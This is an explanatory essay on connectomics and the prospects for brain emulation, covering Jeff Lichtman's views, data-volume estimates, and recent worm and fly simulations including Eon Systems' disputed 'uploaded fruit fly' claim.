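In January 2015, a commenter who had recently heard Lichtman speak at a conference recalled that his microscope could image about 0.3 cubic millimetres in five weeks, and that software still failed to follow fibres over their full length. That would be about a third of the speed his laboratory had hoped for in 2014, but three times the speed it later managed with the human sample. This is a second-hand account from memory, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. The commenter gave no timeline for emulation.

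Another forum writer, who follows both neuroscience and AI risk, argues that faster progress in connectomics would be good for AI safety, mainly because it would help researchers understand the hypothalamus and brainstem. The writer thinks these regions produce human social instincts, and that designers who understood them might be able to give an AI similar instincts. The writer doesn't cite Lichtman or use his figures, and mentions only in passing that a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex was on its way.

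The same writer hopes for connectomes of whole monkey or ape brains in the 2020s and of human brains in the 2030s, if all goes well. If a human connectome already existed when researchers learned to build AI that works like a brain, emulation might follow soon after. But a connectome alone would not be enough for emulation, and the writer expects brain-like AI to come first. The dates look optimistic. They come from a conversation with someone in the field, and as of 2026 nobody had mapped even a whole mouse brain.

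The writer of a 2026 memo is more doubtful that emulation will arrive in time to matter. The memo draws on Lichtman's data indirectly, by taking the proofreading time per neuron from the 2025 report and scaling it up to a whole human brain. The writer expects AI to match people at most intellectual work within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and thinks human emulation is unlikely to come before that. Very capable AI could then do the proofreading, but people or robots would still have to prepare tissue, image it and test the method on mice. The writer thinks these steps would take at least six months, and more likely over a year.

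The conclusion therefore depends more on imaging and testing than on the proofreading figure from Lichtman's sample. The memo mistakenly says that 20 microscopes scanned a mouse brain in four years, when Zanichelli and colleagues had only calculated that 20 machines could do this. It scales this up to a human brain and gets 190,000 years of microscope time. Collins and colleagues' figure is more than five times higher, mainly because they used the speed of a real project and smaller voxels.

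### A sceptic's reading of the mouse reconstruction

In his August 2015 post *Reconstructing a brain*, the biologist PZ Myers cited the mouse cortex reconstruction by Lichtman's group to argue against people who think that slicing and scanning a brain would be enough to upload it. Myers had once sliced fish brains for electron microscopy by hand, and he admired how much of the work the group had automated. But he pointed out that mapping a minute fraction of a mouse brain had taken a colossal effort.

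Myers also objected that staining the tissue with osmium tetroxide, as the group did, changes its chemistry and destroys much of its molecular information. The images show the shapes of cells and synapses, but researchers can only infer how the cells behave or respond to drugs.

Later work has weakened the point about effort. Nine years later, the human reconstruction covered a volume about 700,000 times larger than the 2015 piece. People had checked very little of it by hand, so the two are not equally complete, but the size of the 2015 piece was clearly not a lasting limit.

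The point about chemistry is stronger, at least for electron microscopy. The light-microscope method of Tavakoli and colleagues now partly addresses it. They labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses in the same tissue they traced. They also labelled a protein found in gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Myers had noted that the 2015 team found no gap junctions in its sample. Still, a few labelled proteins are far from a full account of how a neuron works, and the method has so far covered only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre at a time.

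Myers also quotes a passage in which Kasthuri and colleagues question the idea that neuroscience lacks only data. They accept that some readers may see their work as "a cautionary tale that the task is impossible", but say their own view is more hopeful. The passage supports Myers's warning that a map is not an explanation, but it doesn't show that they thought emulation was impossible, because the task they mean is connectomics.

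### Does the amount of data rule out emulation?

The zettabyte figure can easily make emulation sound impossible, though Myers doesn't argue from data volume. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's digital storage totalled about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Uncompressed images of one human brain would fill at least an eighth of that.

One reply is that nobody has to keep the images after extracting the wiring graph. The best example is the hemibrain, a large central part of a fruit fly's brain with about 25,000 neurons. Researchers at Janelia and Google published a map of it in 2020. The images took up more than 20 terabytes and the wiring graph only 26 megabytes, nearly 800,000 times less. This reduction is much larger than the one Lichtman's figures imply for a human brain, partly because a compact list can combine all the synapses between two neurons into one entry.

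A project could also compress the images as they arrive, so it never has to store them all at full size. Collins and colleagues cite software that shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times with little effect on later segmentation. At that ratio, 2 to 2.8 zettabytes would become 16 to 22 exabytes. Moving the data looks manageable too. Imaging a human brain in one year would produce about 600 terabits a second before compression, and Google has built data-centre networks that carry about 20 times as much. Storage would be expensive, but that isn't a good reason to think emulation is impossible.

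Discarding the images does not reduce the 1.05 million years of microscope time, however, because a microscope has to record every voxel before anyone can discard it.

Discarding the images also makes errors permanent. Proofreaders correct a wiring graph by checking it against the images, and better software can reanalyse old images. If the team behind the 2024 human sample had kept only the graph, nobody could have found the synapses that the software missed. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend keeping enough raw data from the first whole-brain projects to show the structures inside cells, because nobody knows yet which details an emulation needs. Discarding the images makes more sense once researchers can trust the software and know what to extract.

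The remaining problem is physiology, since a wiring graph can't include information missing from the images. Models based on the fruit fly connectome have correctly predicted how some circuits for feeding and grooming work, but the modellers had to make assumptions about the strength of synapses and the chemicals they release. As of 2025, nobody had simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at even their normal resting levels.

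## What does Lichtman himself say about simulating a brain?

Lichtman agrees that a wiring graph leaves out much of what a simulation would need. He has discussed the problem mainly in a 2026 essay and in interviews, most fully with Sean Carroll in December 2024. He doubts that anyone will turn a human brain into a working computer model, but he doesn't call it impossible in principle.

### The exchange with Carroll

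When Carroll asked about efforts to map the human brain, Lichtman said that a mouse brain is the most anyone can aim for at present, and that a human map would take up a zettabyte, which nobody would know how to handle. Carroll suggested that this dampened hopes of simulating a human being in a computer. Lichtman replied that "even simulating a worm in a computer is a challenge", although a worm has only about 300 nerve cells. He said he was "not too worried", apparently because he thought simulated people were a long way off. He said the best anyone can do may be to describe a brain in complete detail, which is very different from predicting its behaviour.

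Lichtman's answer points to a problem other than the data volume Carroll had asked about. An adult worm's brain has only about 8,000 synapses, so storage can't be what makes it hard to simulate. Earlier in the interview, Lichtman had agreed with Carroll that a simulation would take much more data than the connectome, but he thought the goal was "maybe" realistic for worms.

In *Big Data and the Brain*, Vence reports that Lichtman opened a talk to cell biologists with "It may be stupid to even consider doing this." He was talking about mapping every connection in a brain, not simulating one, and his laboratory was already working towards such a map.

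### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Carroll also asked whether the fruit fly connectome meant researchers could put a fly in a computer and predict what it would do. Lichtman said the hope was to build a "digital twin" of the wiring, send signals into its sensory neurons and get behaviour out of its motor neurons. But a wiring diagram shows only where signals could flow, and he listed several things that determine how they actually flow.

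One is the strength of each synapse, which experience can change without changing the wiring. Another is how each neuron responds to its inputs. The same stimulus can make one neuron fire once and another fire a burst, depending on the channels in their membranes that let charged particles through. Lichtman thinks predicting a neuron's response from its channels alone would be too complicated, and that it is easier to stimulate the cell and record what happens. Nobody could do that with a chemically preserved brain. Neurons also release modulators, chemicals that can change how whole circuits behave.

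His last item is timing, since a neuron may fire only if enough inputs arrive together. Timing is less of a separate problem than the others, because a simulation with the right synapse strengths, cell responses and signal delays would produce much of it.

### Differences between identical worms

When Carroll asked whether all worms have the same connectome, Lichtman described a study he co-authored, Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues' *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (2021). The team mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms (Lichtman recalled 12) at ages from hatching to adulthood. About 43% of the connections between cells varied from worm to worm.

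The variable connections were mostly weak and contained 16% of the synapses. In adults, they had 1.4 synapses on average, while stable connections had 6.6. Lichtman called the variable connections unique to each animal. But the study classed a connection as variable if it was missing from at least one worm and its presence showed no consistent trend with age, so several worms could share one.

Lichtman thinks the weak connections may be noise, or may keep cells active without carrying a specific message. If so, a simulation could get many of them wrong and still behave like a worm. But Witvliet and colleagues compared only the worms' anatomy, so they couldn't test this. Anyone copying a particular worm would have to map that worm, because many of the weak connections differ between worms.

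Individual differences probably matter more in people. In *Behind the Largest Human Brain Reconstruction to Date*, an undated interview with Harry Salt that followed the 2024 human reconstruction, Lichtman said that people probably store many of their memories in their wiring. Hayworth makes a similar claim in his case for preserving brains. Lichtman also suggested that the rare, very strong connections in the human sample might be memories or well-practised responses, such as braking at a red light.

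Lichtman argued that weak connections alone would be too inefficient. If every neuron needed ten inputs to fire, a signal passing through ten stages would need 10 billion neurons firing together. He said this was more than the brain contains, but the brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the chain would need an eleventh stage to exceed that number. The calculation also assumes that no neuron serves more than one branch of the chain. The idea remains a guess because the sample shows where the strong connections are but not what they do.

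### The problem of getting a human brain

To map a human brain accurately, researchers would need to preserve it before it decays. Lichtman told Carroll that most donated brains go into fixative 20 to 40 hours after death. By then fine structures may have swollen, so researchers can't be sure whether what they see is normal. He didn't know how anyone could get a fresh enough brain "without breaking the law, or breaking someone's heart."

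Hayworth's answer is to let terminally ill patients choose to have the process begin before they die. Lichtman was uncomfortable even with waiting at a bedside to chemically preserve someone's brain at the moment of death. This is a serious obstacle to copying people, but it doesn't affect whether a well-preserved brain could be simulated, and it doesn't apply to mice.

### Describing a brain and understanding it

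Lichtman often says that people can describe a brain but may never understand it. By understanding, he means having a shorter description that makes the details unnecessary, and he thinks there may not be one for the brain. He compares the brain to New York City, where so much happens at once that it makes little sense to say you understand the place. He and Carroll also compared it to a dictionary. You can learn that a dictionary is alphabetical, but no summary can replace the words in it.

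This is a weak argument against emulation, because an emulation could work even if nobody could explain it. Lichtman accepted something similar in a 2020 interview with the neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts for Nautilus. He said that the workings of a network with a human brain's wiring would be as obscure to people as those of deep learning, and that such machines wouldn't need us. Guitchounts reported that Lichtman found the idea of such a network scary.

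But people who build an emulation do need to understand the parts. They have to know, for example, how a synapse of a given size behaves and which chemicals they can safely ignore. If Lichtman is right that a brain can't be compressed much, they may be able to leave out few details. They also need a way to check the result, but Lichtman told Carroll that nobody has a full description of any animal's behaviour, so even a worm simulation can't be checked against a complete one.

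Lichtman is not a sceptic in principle about simulating a brain. Asked whether neuroscientists generally think the mind is purely physical, he said, "I don't think there's any magic in there other than enormous complexity". Miguel Nicolelis, by contrast, thinks no computer could reproduce a brain.

### His remarks on mind uploading

Lichtman commented most directly on uploading in his interview with Salt. He brought up his former colleague Hayworth, who he said hoped to upload someone's consciousness. Salt asked whether he thought a digital twin of a brain would replicate consciousness, and Lichtman answered, "I don't." He called himself "a little skeptical" and thought it unlikely that human minds running on computers would replace artificial intelligence, but added that he might be missing something.

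He gave two main reasons. The first was that a wiring diagram leaves out ion channels and the amount of transmitter released at each synapse. This is an objection to copying only the wiring, and including those details in a model would partly answer it. The second was that sense organs drive the brain's activity, so a simulation would need working eyes and ears and some way to act. Researchers can simulate a body too, so this adds work but isn't a fundamental barrier. Lichtman himself told Carroll that people can think in a dark room with nothing stimulating them.

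His doubt about consciousness is also hard to interpret, because he told Carroll he wasn't sure what the word meant. He was willing to call any living thing conscious if it responds to its surroundings, even an amoeba, but he didn't say whether a computer could be conscious.

Lichtman gave no date for uploading in either interview, but he told Salt that he didn't expect anyone to map a whole human brain in his lifetime. He also questioned whether a full map would be worth making, since it might teach scientists little once small samples stop producing surprises, and much of it would reflect one person's experiences. Someone who wants to upload that person would want the map because of those experiences.

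### The 2026 essay with Viren Jain

In *From Pixels to Minds* (2026), Lichtman and Viren Jain, who leads the connectomics team at Google, are more hopeful about simulation. They propose judging whether scientists understand a circuit by whether they can simulate its activity accurately, predict the effects of silencing cells or cutting connections, and generate realistic artificial connectomes.

This definition of understanding differs from the one Lichtman gave Carroll. A perfect simulation that nobody could summarise would count as understanding only under the new definition. Lichtman had been moving toward that definition for years. In 2020 he told Guitchounts that the meaning of "understanding" had to evolve, and compared brain research to making money on the stock market by using data well, without necessarily grasping the economics.

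Lichtman also keeps his main objection in the essay. He and Jain write that "structure alone is insufficient" and that relating the worm's wiring to its behaviour has been much harder than people expected. They add a possible way to fill the gap. Researchers would record the activity of some neurons in a piece of tissue, then map the wiring of the same piece. They would then use an AI model to search for the synapse strengths and cell properties that best reproduce the recordings, given that wiring.

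Lichtman's laboratory has data that could help test this. He told Salt that researchers at Janelia had recorded neurons throughout the brain of a young zebrafish during ten behaviours, and that his group had then imaged the same fish. But different combinations of settings may fit the same recordings, so a good fit wouldn't prove the settings were right. A preserved human brain would be harder still, because nobody could record from it. The AI would have to learn the rules from other brains, and the 2025 emulation report identifies recordings as the scarcest kind of data.

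The essay adds to Lichtman's position but doesn't retract his doubts. Its proposals are about circuits. It mentions "detailed computational replicas of brain activity" only in a question about what they would mean for ideas such as free will, and it gives no date for them.

### Worm and fly simulations in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on worms supports Lichtman's remark that simulating one is a challenge. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms. They could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, but they didn't model the senses or produce behaviour. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that connects neural activity to movement and could predict how a worm moved from recordings kept out of the training data. But each experiment captured only some of the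 neurons, so the model was simplified to treat neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour was known, and it doesn't reproduce how they drive each other.

Claims about flies have been much bolder. In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the startup Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." He said it had "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain how Eon measured this. The company's video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom itself, and eating.

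In a technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company said it had combined an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons with an existing virtual body. A few of the brain model's outputs determined when the body turned, walked or groomed, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, computed the leg movements. Eon described the visual activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had little effect on behaviour. It also said the work didn't prove that structure alone could recover everything a fly does.

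The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objected to the word "uploaded" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026). It argued that the body's built-in routines could make almost any signal, even random noise, look like fly behaviour. In its view, an emulation must match both the activity inside a real brain and the animal's behaviour, and an upload should carry an individual's memories.

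The objection is sound, because lifelike movement doesn't require a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies realistically, controlled by a network trained on fly behaviour. Another team even made a virtual fly walk using a worm's connectome, by training software to translate the worm network's signals into fly movements.

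A later study included the kind of control that Eon's demonstration lacked. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from one fly's brain and nerve cord, without tuning the model to the task. Their virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. It reached only 18% when they shuffled which neurons connected to which, but kept each neuron's number of connections and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The body was the same in both cases, so the real wiring mattered.

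A hand-written rule steered the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right, and the network mainly supplied a value for how strongly to approach or avoid the odour. When the researchers fixed that value near its normal level in a simpler arena, flies with shuffled wiring reached 2.55 of 3 sources on average. The experiment therefore shows that the wiring can produce a useful approach signal, but not that it can compute how to navigate.

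The model's failures also fit Lichtman's warning about missing information. Odours activated 68% of the model's neurons in a region flies use to learn smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and the activity continued after the odour stopped. To get a realistic response, Minnick and colleagues had to weaken one group of connections to 15% of their original strength. Without that change, the virtual fly learned to avoid an odour even when the odour was absent during training. The connectome records only chemical synapses, so an escape signal failed to reach the virtual fly's muscles until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand.
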